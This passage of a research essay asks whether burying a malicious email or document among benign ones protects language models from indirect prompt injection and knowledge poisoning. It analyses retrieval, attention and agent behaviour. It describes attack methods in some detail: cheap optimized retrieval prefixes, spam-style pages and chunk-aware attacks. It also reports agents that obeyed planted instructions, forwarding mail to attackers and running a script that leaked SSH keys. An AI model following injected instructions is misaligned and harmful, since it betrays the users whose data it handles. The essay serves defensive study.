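# Does surrounding a malicious item with benign text protect a language model?

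## What dilution by volume means

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now read email on people's behalf. A worker might ask such an assistant to summarize an inbox of 200 messages. Suppose 199 come from colleagues, customers and newsletters, and one comes from an attacker and tells the assistant to forward the sales forecast to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, the attacker gets the forecast without the worker clicking on anything. Real products have had flaws of this kind. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot assistant through which a malicious email could extract sensitive data with no action by the user.

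Attacks like this one often fail, and the 199 harmless messages seem to be part of the reason. Dilution by volume is the drop in an attack's success caused by adding benign items around the malicious one without changing the attack itself. The malicious item can be any email, passage, web page, file or training document that the attacker controls.

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. Its context window is all the text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens. A company's whole mail archive will rarely fit, so many systems add a search step, called retrieval, which picks the stored documents that go into the window. In the usual design, a separate program turns the user's question and each document into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then ranks the documents by how similar their lists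 are to the question's and passes the best few, often five or ten, to the model. An agent is a model that can also act, for instance by sending mail or clicking through a website.

Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a model reads as data. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) formally describes how an application merges the user's instruction with external content that may contain an instruction of its own. Both reach the model as ordinary text in one prompt, and it has no reliable way to tell them apart. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) confirmed about 15,400 planted instructions in web pages and server responses, many of them put there by site owners who wanted to confuse or identify AI crawlers.

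Knowledge poisoning uses a false statement where injection uses an instruction. The attacker adds a document saying, for example, that a supplier has changed its bank account, and waits for someone to ask about it. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) makes the same distinction between malicious knowledge and malicious instructions. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) lists the usual assumptions about the attacker, who can write to part of the document store but has no control over users' questions and little or no access to the inner workings of the search or the model.

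Researchers score both kinds of attack by the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker reaches the goal. This rate can include outcomes the attack didn't cause. In the code-review task of *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), where the attacker wants the model to approve a code change, GPT-4.1 approved it in 27% of trials with no attack. The rate also depends on how success is scored. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) poisoned one retrieved passage for each of 100 questions. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 of the replies, but a second model judged that only 35 endorsed it.

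### Share, amount and position

People who say that an attack "got lost in the volume" may mean the malicious item's share of the text, the absolute amount of benign text, or the item's position. One of these can change while another stays the same. If all emails are the same length, one malicious email among ten makes up 10% of the text, and so do ten among a hundred, but the first inbox holds nine harmless emails and the second holds ninety.

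Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, asked three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to pick out hateful, offensive or toxic sentences from a numbered list. In one experiment they fixed the number of harmful sentences and added only harmless ones, up to 200 sentences in total, because a ratio would have mixed two factors and left it unclear which of them drove the effect. The models found fewer of the harmful sentences as the list grew. This is the closest published work to dilution as defined here, though it measures detection. Missing a harmful sentence is a failure in moderation, but overlooking an attacker's instruction would protect the worker with the inbox. The result makes it plausible that volume can hide an item from a model, but it does not show how often a model would have obeyed that item.

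The position of the malicious item also matters, and its effect differs by task. Yi and colleagues tested models of the GPT-4 generation and found that instructions at the end of the external content succeeded more often than those at the beginning or in the middle. In Liu and colleagues' tests on long documents, instructions in the middle or at the end worked better than those at the beginning. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that detection was best when the item was at the beginning. For an agent, position can also mean how late in a sequence of tool calls the planted text arrives, and *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) computes a separate success rate for each depth.

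It is easy to change all three quantities at once without noticing. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, ran a public contest in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant. The participants were adaptive attackers, meaning that they knew the defenses and could change their attacks to suit them. On one level the assistant summarized two emails, with the attacker's email last. On another it summarized ten, with the attacker's in the middle. Against the model GPT-4o-mini, teams had their lowest success rate on the two-email level, which is the reverse of what dilution would predict. But the share, the amount and the position all differed between the levels, so the comparison can't settle which of them mattered. Liu and colleagues admit to a similar gap: their length experiments establish that added benign text has an effect, and they cannot say how much of it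 comes from dilution and how much from position. (The thing that gets diluted, in their account, may be the defense.)

Truncation is different from dilution. When the text exceeds the context window, the software cuts some of it off, and a malicious email in the missing part cannot affect the model. Adding mail makes this more likely, so a careless tester can mistake truncation for dilution. But truncation results from a fixed length limit, removes wanted and unwanted text alike, and stops mattering once the vendor offers a longer window. A fair test of dilution requires checking that all the text fits.

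Dilution also excludes defenses that deliberately use the benign documents. Dahal and Xiong tested two such defenses, KeywordAgg and TrustRAG. KeywordAgg, which they adapted from an earlier system called RobustRAG, aggregates keywords across the retrieved passages, so that a lone false passage is weighed against the others. TrustRAG filters the passages and tries to resolve conflicts between them. Both use a deliberately chosen rule for weighing documents against each other, and that rule can be tested. Such rules sometimes fail. With one poisoned passage per question on the question set HotpotQA, KeywordAgg removed the attacker's answer from 15 replies and introduced it into 15 others.

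### The chain an attack has to pass

An attack on the inbox has to get through several steps. First, the search has to return the malicious email. Then the email's text has to enter the model's context window. In a simple assistant these two steps happen together, but an agent may receive a list of subject lines and open only some of the messages. Next, the model has to attend to the text, which means giving it weight when computing a reply. Text with very little weight has very little influence. Finally, the model has to follow the instruction or, in the case of knowledge poisoning, treat the statement as true.

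The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step:

P(success) = P(retrieval) × P(reading | retrieval) × P(attention | reading) × P(compliance | attention)

The vertical bar stands for "given", so each factor concerns only the trials that passed the previous step. "Compliance" here covers both following the malicious item and believing it. If any factor is zero, the attack fails. Attention is a matter of degree and can't be observed directly in the reply, so most experiments measure the last two factors together, as the rate of compliance among trials in which the model read the item.

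Other researchers divide the chain similarly. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) treats retrieval as necessary for a poisoning attack to succeed, with the misleading content taking effect only afterwards. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) argue that an attack on an email agent succeeds only if a whole sequence of events occurs, and they model each transition using only the emails that reached the previous stage.

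The email contest shows the arithmetic on real data. In its first phase, Abdelnabi and colleagues collected about 371,000 submissions. The search retrieved 362,000 of them, and 180,000 of those got past the detectors. Of these, 7,200 made the assistant call its email tool, 6,100 with the right address and 3,000 with the right content as well. Multiplying the conditional probabilities of each stage gives a success rate of roughly 0.98 × 0.50 × 0.04 × 0.85 × 0.49, or 0.8%. This rate doesn't measure dilution, because the detectors are a designed defense. The 0.98 is also a poor guide to ordinary inboxes, because two of the four levels put the attacker's email into the context window automatically.

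The same data show why the formula needs conditional probabilities. Of the emails that the detectors caught, 19% made the assistant call the tool, compared with only 4% of those that got past. Emails blunt enough to work were also easier to catch. Multiplying the share that evaded detection by the overall rate of tool calls would therefore give an answer nearly three times too high.

A single attack success rate "conflates failures at different layers", in the words of *Weighing the Envelope* (2026). The two kinds of failure that matter most for dilution are non-encounter, where the model never reads the malicious item, and resistance, where it reads the item but does not act on it. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), a test of agent software over 14,560 runs, reports enough detail to suggest that most of the failed attacks were cases of resistance. The attack fully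 succeeded in 5.6% of runs, 68.4% ended in an explicit refusal, and in another 21.6% the planted content reached the model without causing even a partial success.

Other tests are harder to interpret because the agent may never read the attack. In one task from WASP, a set of attacks on web agents, the agent had to post a fixed comment on a software issue. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, noticed that an agent could do this without reading the issue's description, which contained the attack, so a failed attack might not have reflected the model's judgment. They rewrote the task so that the right comment depended on the description.

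### An invented inbox

The numbers in this example are invented. An archive holds many thousands of emails, one of them malicious, and a worker asks the assistant about a current project. The search picks the malicious email with probability 0.02. The model reads whatever the search picks, and if it reads the malicious email, it complies with probability 0.6. The attack therefore succeeds with probability 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012, or 1.2%. In 1,000 trials, the model would not see the email in 980, would read it and resist in 8, and would comply in 12.

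Now the attacker rewrites the email to match the worker's question closely, so it is retrieved almost every time. The success rate rises to about 60%, even though the model and the benign mail are unchanged. Someone who had looked only at the earlier rate of 1.2% might have called the assistant robust, although it had resisted only 8 of the 20 attacks that reached it.

Both figures are plausible. Chang and colleagues found that ordinary planted text almost never turns up in a realistic search, while text written to suit the search nearly always does. As for compliance, Liu and colleagues tested attacks on GPT-5.6 with the planted text certain to be in the context window. The most effective hand-written attack they tried, in which the attacker poses as someone in authority, succeeded 61% of the time.

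A second invented inbox has the same 1.2% success rate for a different reason. Here the malicious email is certain to be retrieved, but the surrounding mail somehow lowers the model's compliance rate from 0.6 to 0.012. The attacker gains nothing by matching the worker's question, and would need to write an email that the model obeys even when other mail surrounds it. That may be easy or hard, but it is a different problem, and the two inboxes can't be told apart by success rate alone.

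### Accidental defense

In the first inbox, the protection came from a search engine built to find relevant mail, which left out the attack because it was irrelevant. This is an accidental defense, meaning protection that nobody designed and that follows from some other property or weakness of the system. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a real case in which poisoning attacks became much less effective when the researchers expanded the document collections, apparently because the larger collections put more correct passages among the top five results. The paper suggests that adding relevant content can "passively improve" robustness.

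An agent's lack of capability can also protect it. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested the web agents of that time. The agents began to follow planted instructions in 16 to 86% of trials but completed the attacker's goal in at most 17%, because they weren't capable enough to finish the attack. They warned that more capable agents might therefore be more vulnerable unless developers added proper safeguards.

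An accidental defense can stop real attacks while it lasts, but nobody maintains it, and a better search engine or a more capable model may remove it without anyone noticing. The definition of dilution also holds the attack fixed, but an adaptive attacker has no reason to keep using the same attack. To assess each way that volume stops an attack, we therefore need to know which factor in the chain it lowers and whether an attacker can raise that factor again.

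## When the model never reads the malicious item

An attack in an email can fail because the model never reads it. The search may return other emails, or an agent may finish its task before it opens the one with the attack.

### How embedding search leaves a text out

Engineers call the program that turns texts into lists of numbers an embedding model, and they call each list an embedding. The models that Chang and colleagues describe produce lists of 768 to 4,096 numbers. One can picture an embedding as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows u and v:

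sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and ‖u‖ is the length of the arrow u. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Top-k selection means keeping only the k most similar documents. With k = 5, a malicious document reaches the model only if

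sim(question, malicious document) > sim(question, fifth-best benign document)

Adding benign text helps when it matches the question well enough to outrank the malicious item. Suppose a worker asks how to claim travel expenses. Five more emails about travel expenses might push the malicious one out of the top five, but another thousand newsletters on other subjects won't change the result because none of them will rank near the top five. A large archive protects the model mainly because it is more likely to contain five documents that fit the question well.

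Chang and colleagues tested this on 11 standard collections from BEIR, a set of search benchmarks that covers finance, medicine, fact-checking and other subjects. For each of 100 questions per collection, they added one malicious document, which told the model to answer "Yes" whatever the question was, and checked whether it came up in the top five results. Without further help, it never came up in any collection, small or large. The largest, MS MARCO, has 8.8 million passages. Chang and colleagues give 26,000 documents as the smallest size, but some collections may have been smaller. They put SciFact, a set of scientific abstracts, at 52,000 documents, whereas Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) count 5,183 in *SearchInject*.

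The document failed because an instruction to say "Yes" has little to do with the questions people ask. Some of the attack texts that Chang and colleagues measured had a similarity of about −0.1 to the question. Even on the medical collection NFCorpus, where benign documents matched the questions relatively poorly, the fifth most similar benign document averaged about 0.64.

### What a short prefix changes

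Chang and colleagues then put a short string of tokens in front of the malicious text. This prefix moves the document's embedding close to the question's, whatever the rest of the document contains. On average, the document reached the top five for 28% of questions with three tokens, 63% with five, and 94% with ten. With ten tokens, the lowest rates were 74% on MS MARCO and 78% on ArguAna, a collection of arguments, while the rate was 100% on five collections.

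The attacker must know or guess the question and have ordinary paid access to the embedding model, but does not need to see the other documents. A prefix for one question cost $0.21 with OpenAI's embedding model and at most $0.76 with the most expensive model tested. On the financial collection FiQA, the attack put the malicious item in the top five results for every question with seven of eight embedding models, and for 90% of questions with OpenAI's. Larger and newer models were no safer.

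The main baseline was an older trick, copying the user's question into the malicious text, and it worked much less reliably than the prefix. On ArguAna, the malicious text reached the top five for only about 20% of questions, even when the copied text was long. Agents also tend to reword a question before they search, and in one of the email tasks the copied question succeeded in only 56% of searches, compared with 100% for the prefix.

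The size of the collection had no visible effect on the attack, but the similarity of the benign documents to the question did. On MS MARCO, the fifth-closest benign document had an average similarity of 0.75 to the question when the malicious document was retrieved, and as much as 0.82 when it wasn't. So benign documents offer some protection even against an optimized attack if enough of them are very close to the question, though the owner of an inbox can't easily arrange that.

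Chang and colleagues also tried three defenses. Rewording the user's question before the search lowered the attack's retrieval rate by less than 10% on most collections, though on the COVID research collection the rate fell to about 44%. An attacker who prepared for several wordings reversed this drop. The second defense was a filter based on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text and so tends to flag unnatural writing. On FiQA, ordinary documents averaged 46.6 and malicious ones 154.1, but a trivial change to the malicious text lowered its perplexity to 14.4. Finally, blanking out ten tokens at random left the retrieval rate at 100%. Blanking out the prefix helped, but a defender can't reliably find it because many of its tokens are common words such as "business".

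However, a prefix made for one embedding model often fails on another. Prefixes made for the seven other models reached the top five results of OpenAI's model for at most 30% of questions. Chang and colleagues suspect that an attacker needs to know, or guess well, which kind of embedding model the target uses.

To see what happens after retrieval, the researchers used the Enron archive, a public collection of real emails from the collapsed energy company. They picked a user with at least 50 sent and 50 received emails, had a language model write ten questions that this user might often ask, and planted one malicious email per question. When the user asked an ordinary work question that required a team of GPT-4o agents to summarize the relevant mail, the strongest version of the attack made the agents run a script that leaked the user's SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other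 computers, in 80% of trials.

A single GPT-4o agent almost never ran the script, and the attack succeeded in only 2 to 4% of trials, although the search returned the malicious email every time. Chang and colleagues suggest that the team behaved differently because the agent that runs code received the script from a trusted teammate and never saw the email it came from. The benign emails in the archive don't explain the difference, because the search returned the malicious email despite them in both setups.

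### Text on the right subject needs no prefix

Off-topic instructions are the easiest attacks for a search to leave out. Knowledge poisoning is harder to exclude because a false statement is usually about what the user wants to know. When Chang and colleagues planted false documents without a prefix, the search returned them for 46% of questions on MS MARCO, 56% on Natural Questions (a set of real Google queries) and 100% on HotpotQA, which has 5.2 million passages.

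The style of the false text also affects its ranking. Guo (2026), in *CiteShade*, planted false texts among about 500 documents. One-sentence statements ranked in the top five 26 to 39% of the time. Longer, encyclopedia-style passages written by a language model did so 97% of the time and ranked first for 44% of questions. The genuine evidence usually ranked at or near the top as well, so the model could still compare the false account with a true one.

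Attackers can also get an instruction retrieved by putting it on a page with text relevant to the query. Zhou and colleagues built pages that each contained an instruction and used tricks that spammers have long used on search engines, such as filling a title with the words of an expected query. They tested four kinds of page on 300 scientific claims. The pages reached the top ten results in 94% of cases under keyword search, 85% under an older method of searching by meaning, and 92% under a mix of the two.

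Each of those pages targeted a known query. An attacker may not know the query, but part of it can be enough. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) reports that a page planted using two randomly chosen words from a long SciFact query reached the model in 39.5% of cases under a mixed search. An attacker targeting a sales team can probably guess two words its members will search for.

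The 0% for plain malicious text therefore applies to attackers who make no effort to get their text found. It may well be right for many crude attacks sent in bulk, but it's a poor guide to emails written with a particular company in mind.

### Further chances to drop out

Real systems often search in more than one step, and most cut long documents into chunks and search the chunks separately. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a malicious document's similarity to the question remains in its best chunk. With the smallest chunks tested, three existing attacks kept only about 30 to 34% of it, and all their documents fell below the level that normally survives later filtering. An attack designed with chunking in mind kept 81%, and only 7% of its documents fell below that level.

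Many systems also use a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each candidate document and puts the candidates in a new order. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, trained rerankers on ordinary documents only, with no examples of attacks. One of them cut the success of a prompt injection attack from 67.2% to 2.4%. They call this a "free lunch", and it comes close to a pure accidental defense. (It isn't entirely accidental, because they also added the user's question to every candidate, which removes the advantage of a malicious document that already contains it.)

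The same reranker had much less effect on plain disinformation, which fell from 37.0% to 27.6%. This fits the retrieval tests, where text that really is about the question was hard to exclude. Yang and colleagues then designed an attack for systems with rerankers, and it achieved strong results with a single planted document.

Combining keyword search with search by meaning can also help. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that a simple mix of the two blocked every attack tested that had used the embedding model's internal gradients to shape its text. But the spam pages of Zhou and colleagues did very well against a mixed search, probably because a page full of the question's own words scores well on both searches, while text shaped for an embedding model needn't share many words with the question.

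Chang and colleagues didn't test rerankers or mixed search, so their near-100% figure may be too high for systems that have them. These steps make the model less likely to read the attack because they filter for relevance more strictly. Adding more unrelated mail wouldn't have the same effect.

### Agents that stop early

An agent can miss an attack even when no search engine filters what it reads. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Mohammadreza Rashidi studied agents that alternate between reasoning and calling tools, such as a calendar lookup or a file reader. Rashidi wrote 20 scenarios and planted an instruction in the result of the first tool, the second, and so on up to the fifth. Rashidi counted an attack as successful if the agent took an action that contained the attacker's target, such as sending an email to the attacker's address.

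With GPT-4o-mini, the success rate fell from 60% at the first tool result to 20%, 10%, 0% and 0% at the later ones. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that the model becomes more careful as it gathers benign information. Rashidi also recorded whether the agent had got far enough to read the attack, and those counts suggest a different explanation:

| Tool result with the attack | Never read | Read but not followed | Followed | Success in all 20 trials | Success where the agent read the attack |
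|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 6 | 12 | 60% | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| Second | 13 | 3 | 4 | 20% | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Third | 13 | 5 | 2 | 10% | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| Fourth | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0 of 4 |
| Fifth | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 of 1 |

Attacks succeeded less often mostly because the model never read the malicious item. If GPT-4o-mini had kept following two thirds of the attacks it read, the seven it read at the second tool result would have produced 4.7 successes, close to the actual 4. Not reading the item therefore accounts for about 7.3 of the eight successes lost between the first result and the second, and about 7.3 of the ten lost between the first and the third.

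In one scenario, a user asks what meetings are on the calendar this week. When the attack was in the calendar result, the agent sent an email to the attacker. When the attack was in the contact list, which came second in the planned sequence, the agent read the calendar, answered the question and stopped without opening the contact list, because it had no reason to.

The samples are too small to show whether GPT-4o-mini also became more resistant. The last column falls at every step, and Rashidi argues that earlier benign results may give the agent a settled view of its task, so that a late instruction looks out of place. That would be a real effect of benign text on the model. But a significance test (Fisher's exact test) on 12 of 18 against 2 of 7 gives p ≈ 0.18, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance fairly often. Pooling all the later positions gives 6 of 19 and p ≈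 0.05, which is borderline, and the pooled trials reuse the same 20 scenarios.

There are other problems with reading a trend into these figures. The tasks in which an agent reaches a third tool are not a random selection, and they may differ from other tasks in how natural the attacker's request seems. In one of the two successes at the third position, the agent had called the planted tool first, so the attack didn't arrive late. Rashidi acknowledges several rival explanations and says that separating them would take further experiments, such as padding the context with neutral tool results. Padding would test dilution directly and should be affordable, since all 460 trials in the study cost less than 36 cents in model fees.

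The zeros at the fourth and fifth positions are even weaker evidence, because every scenario needed at most three tools. An agent saw a fourth result only if it made extra calls, which happened in very few trials. Raising the limit on the agent's turns from five to seven made no difference. An assistant that has to read thirty files to do its job would reach the fourth file, so it would not have this protection there.

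An attacker can also put the instruction where the agent has to read it. To summarize a financial report, an agent must find the file and then read it. In the four file scenarios, the attack succeeded three times at the second tool result and twice at the first. Stopping early protects an agent from text it doesn't need, but an attacker who understands the task will avoid putting the instruction in that text.

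### What a single success rate hides

Rashidi ran the same scenarios on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the attack succeeded in 0% of trials at every position. When the attack was in the first tool result, however, Haiku called no tool in 9 of the 20 trials, so it never read the attack. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and did not follow the attack. Only those 11 trials are evidence of resistance, and with so few, a true compliance rate as high as 28% is still compatible with zero successes.

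Haiku made no tool call in nine trials, partly because it is a less active agent. It also called no tools in nine scenarios when there was no attack, compared with two for GPT-4o-mini. Rashidi warns that Haiku's rate would move toward GPT-4o-mini's 60% if it had to use tools every time. The 11 cases in which Haiku resisted don't support such a large rise, but the general worry is fair because a later version that looks things up more often would read more attacks, and nobody has measured how it would respond.

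Rashidi's experiments produced a result similar to that of the two invented inboxes, which had equal success rates for different reasons. In another of these experiments, the attack was in the first tool result but asked for the action plainly, without claiming urgency or authority. GPT-4o-mini read it in 18 of 20 trials and followed it in 5, a success rate of 25%. The more forceful attack in the second tool result had a similar success rate of 20%, but the agent read it in only 7 trials and followed it in 4.

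These two situations call for different responses. When the agent reads the attack in 18 of 20 trials, the wording matters a lot, and a version that gave the agent a new role succeeded in 15. When it reads the attack in only 7, no wording could succeed in more than 7 trials unless the attacker put the instruction somewhere the agent reads more often. A defender who knows only that both rates are around 20% can't tell whether to train the model, clean the tool results or limit what the agent opens. The system with the lower rate might even look safer, although its model obeyed more than half of the attacks it read.

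An agent that resists an instruction may have recognized it as illegitimate and refused it, or may have carried on with its task because the instruction didn't fit. Rashidi could not separate these cases because the classification depended only on how many tools the agent had called. The boundary between resistance and partial success is also uncertain. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, two scoring methods gave nearly the same result for full success, but gave partial compliance rates of 2.0% and 7.3% for the same runs.

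A defense that works on retrieval therefore needs its own measure. Zhou and colleagues built a filter that removes suspicious pages from search results, and it cut the share of planted pages reaching the model by about 83%. They did not test it against attackers who knew about the filter. They also gave two small language models 104 cases in which the planted page was certain to reach the top five results without the filter. The filter removed the page in 83 of them. But even with the filter off, neither model clearly followed the planted instruction in any case, so the experiment could not show that the filter prevented any successful attacks.

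## How attention spreads over a long text

An email in the context window can affect a model's output only if the model gives it some weight. Attention is limited, so, roughly speaking, each added email leaves less of it for the malicious one. People who see volume as a safeguard often have this effect in mind, but it is much less clear that it stops attacks.

### From scores to weights

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. These layers contain attention heads, small units that update a token's vector with information from the tokens before it. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. To update a token, a head computes a query vector, which roughly represents the kind of information needed. For each token it can draw on, the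 head computes a key, which represents the kind of information that token has, and a value, which contains the information itself. The dot product of the query and a key is that token's score.

The head then converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

w_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

Here s_i is the score of token i, n is the number of tokens, and e is about 2.718. Every weight is positive, and the weights add up to one. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. The head then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

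Because the weights add up to one, any new token takes some weight from the others. But a token's weight grows exponentially with its score, so one extra point multiplies its weight, relative to every other token's, by about 2.7.

### One token against many

Suppose that one token in the malicious email scores Δ points above N other tokens, which all have the same score s. Its weight is

w = e^(s+Δ) / (e^(s+Δ) + N·e^s) = 1 / (1 + N·e^(−Δ))

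| Competing tokens (N) | Weight with a lead of 5 | Weight with a lead of 10 | Lead needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 99.5% | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 96% | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | 18% | 11.5 |

If a token's score leads its competitors' scores by 5, increasing the number of competitors from 1,000 to 100,000 cuts its attention weight from 13% to 0.15%. The protection is weaker than this drop suggests, because the lead a token needs to hold a given weight grows only logarithmically with the number of competitors. With N competitors and a lead of Δ, the token gets half the weight when N·e^(−Δ) = 1, or Δ = ln N. A hundredfold increase in benign text therefore raises the required lead by only 4.6 points.

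A loss of 4.6 points matters more in some heads than in others. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to Google's open models Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B and measured the gap between the highest and lowest score in each head. The average gap was 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B, so a loss of 4.6 points would use up most of the range in a typical head. But the widest gaps were 14.8 and 32.7, respectively. If a token scored 14.8 points higher than each of 100,000 others, it would still get about 96% of the weight.

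### Why attention has to spread in the end

Veličković and colleagues also proved that attention must eventually spread out, however well a model has learned to focus. If all scores lie between a minimum m and a maximum M, the numerator in softmax is at most e^M and the denominator is at least n·e^m. No token can therefore get a weight above

e^(M−m) / n

As n grows, this limit shrinks towards zero, provided the scores stay bounded. They stay bounded however long the text gets because a model has a finite vocabulary, its layers apply continuous functions, and attention only averages values. The theorem covers every head that uses ordinary softmax over the whole text.

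The theorem doesn't show that attention spreads out at the text lengths people use. With a gap of 5.7, the limit falls below 1% at about 30,000 tokens, which is a realistic amount of email. With a gap of 14.8, it takes about 260 million tokens. Both figures assume that the gap stays the same in longer texts, which may not be true. The theorem therefore matters least in practice for the heads that are best able to pick out a single token.

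In a small experiment, the same researchers trained a model with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. This is a clear case of attention failing because there are too many items. But the largest test sets were about a thousand times the size of any the model had seen in training, whereas developers train commercial models on long texts.

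### The remedies

When attention spreads too thinly, a model has more trouble finding one clause in a long contract, and researchers have proposed several fixes. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) calls the problem "attention fading" and replaces softmax with a version that multiplies the attention scores by a factor proportional to log n, where n is the length of the text. The gaps between scores then grow as the text gets longer.

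If leads grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of competitors, the formula above gives a token with a lead of 5 among 1,000 competitors a lead of 8.3 among 100,000. It then keeps 4% of the weight, compared with 0.15% under ordinary softmax. For a token that starts with a lead of 8, adding the same amount of benign text increases its weight from 75% to 86%, whereas ordinary softmax would leave it with 3%.

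Some models already use this kind of scaling. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, analyzed a simplified model and found that log n is the critical rate. With less scaling, all tokens collapse towards the same representation, and with more, attention stops moving information between them. They present this result as a justification for the scaling in Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, and in YaRN, a method for extending context windows. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) adjusts the scores differently and reports that models can then handle texts at least 16 times as long as those in training. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), models were better at finding a planted fact in a long text when the scaling factor grew with position than when it was constant.

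*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies a sparse replacement for softmax that gives tokens below a certain score a weight of exactly zero. With this rule, adding a thousand irrelevant emails whose tokens all fall below the threshold would not reduce the weight on the malicious one.

These methods are meant to help models use long texts well, and they work the same way whether the standout token belongs to a contract clause or to an attack. As they become more common, they should weaken whatever protection fading attention happens to provide.

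### From thin attention to a failed attack

Even if attention does spread thinly in a particular model, the attack may still succeed. The formula assumes that the malicious token has the same lead over every benign token, but in real text the leads vary widely. Each benign token adds e^(−Δ) to the denominator, where Δ is now the malicious token's lead over that token. A hundred thousand tokens that trail by 10 points add 4.5, while a hundred tokens that trail by 2 points add 13.5 and so receive three times as much attention.

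*A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) proves that the scaling needed to keep attention focused depends on how many competing keys score close to the highest, and shows that earlier, conflicting scaling laws are special cases of this result. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) finds that the few keys closest to the query govern attention in long texts. These theoretical results resemble the retrieval result, where only closely matching documents offered protection and newsletters on other subjects did not.

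There is a further problem with the inference, which is that the user's instruction is in the same context window. If a token in the attacker's instruction scores s_a and one in the user's instruction scores s_u, then the ratio of their weights is

w_a / w_u = e^(s_a − s_u)

As long as the attention scores stay the same, adding benign text reduces the weight on both instructions in the same proportion, so the ratio between them doesn't change. If a model obeys whichever instruction has more weight, adding more email then won't protect it. The scores can change in later layers, however, because each layer works on the output of the one before.

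A model also has many heads. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 5,120, with 64 in each of its 80 layers. Attention to the attack can fade in most heads while a few still attend strongly to it and pass its content to later layers. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, so at least one head has very likely learned to give instructions high scores.

### Heads that turn to the injected instruction

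In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) measured how much weight the last token of the prompt, which most directly affects the start of the reply, gives to the user's instruction. When the data contained an attack, this weight dropped in certain attention heads and moved to the injected instruction, a shift they call the distraction effect. Attacks that succeeded more often drew more attention away from the user's instruction.

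To find the affected heads, they used 30 random sentences, each with and without a very simple attack, and measured each head's average weight on the user's instruction in both cases. They kept a head only if its average without the attack, minus four standard deviations, was still higher than its average with the attack plus four standard deviations. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, about 0.3% of heads passed, or about three out of 1,024. The "focus score" is the average weight the selected heads put on the user's instruction, and a low score signals an attack.

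The test covered five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and two sets of attacks. AUROC scores were between 0.97 and 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Llama 3, the selected heads scored 0.986 on one of the sets, while an average over all heads scored only 0.821, so averaging over the whole model partly hides what a few heads do.

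In one check, they gave Llama 3 the same instruction with data of different lengths, and the focus score fell only slightly as the data grew. If all tokens had competed equally in the softmax, the score would have fallen much more. In these heads, at least, ordinary data did not compete strongly with an instruction for attention.

The effect is less regular in agents. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) repeated the test on the same five models with tasks from AgentDojo, a set of attacks on agents in which the planted text sits inside long tool results. The average AUROC was 0.57, close to guessing. In the smallest model, 41.7% of attention heads did the opposite, giving the user's instruction a larger share of attention when there was an attack.

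The attacks still affected attention when the tool results were long, though in a different pattern of heads. Kawasaki and Lee trained a classifier on AgentDojo examples that could give each head its own positive or negative weight, and it reached 0.94. Their results don't show that the long tool results hid the attacks from the models, because they measured detection and not whether the attacks worked. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 51 AgentDojo samples.

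### Finding the attack by the attention it draws

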